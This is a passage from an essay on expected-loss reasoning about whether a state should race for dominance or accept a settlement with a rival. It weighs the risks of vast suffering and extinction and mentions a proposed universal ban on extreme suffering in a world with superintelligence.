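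The table assumes that a settlement that holds would involve no vast suffering, which may be too optimistic. Suppose the rival keeps half the world and has the same 10% chance of causing vast suffering there, on half the scale. If we ignore the risk of war under the settlement, its expected loss rises from 2 to 6, and all three people should prefer the bid. If a treaty included a ban on inflicting extreme suffering that removed four-fifths of this risk, the loss would fall to 2.8, and the settlement would again be better for the second and third people. Althaus and his co-authors suggest a universal law of this kind for a world with superintelligence, though enforcing it would require the rival to accept outside scrutiny of how it treats its own subjects.

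The state making the bid may be just as likely as its rival to cause vast suffering in whatever territory it controls. In that case, for someone who considers extinction neutral, the settlement has an expected loss of 10 and the bid 8. But the bid no longer makes a cruel government less likely if humanity survives. Its expected loss is lower only because it has a 20% chance of ending in extinction, which hardly anyone else would accept as a reason to race.
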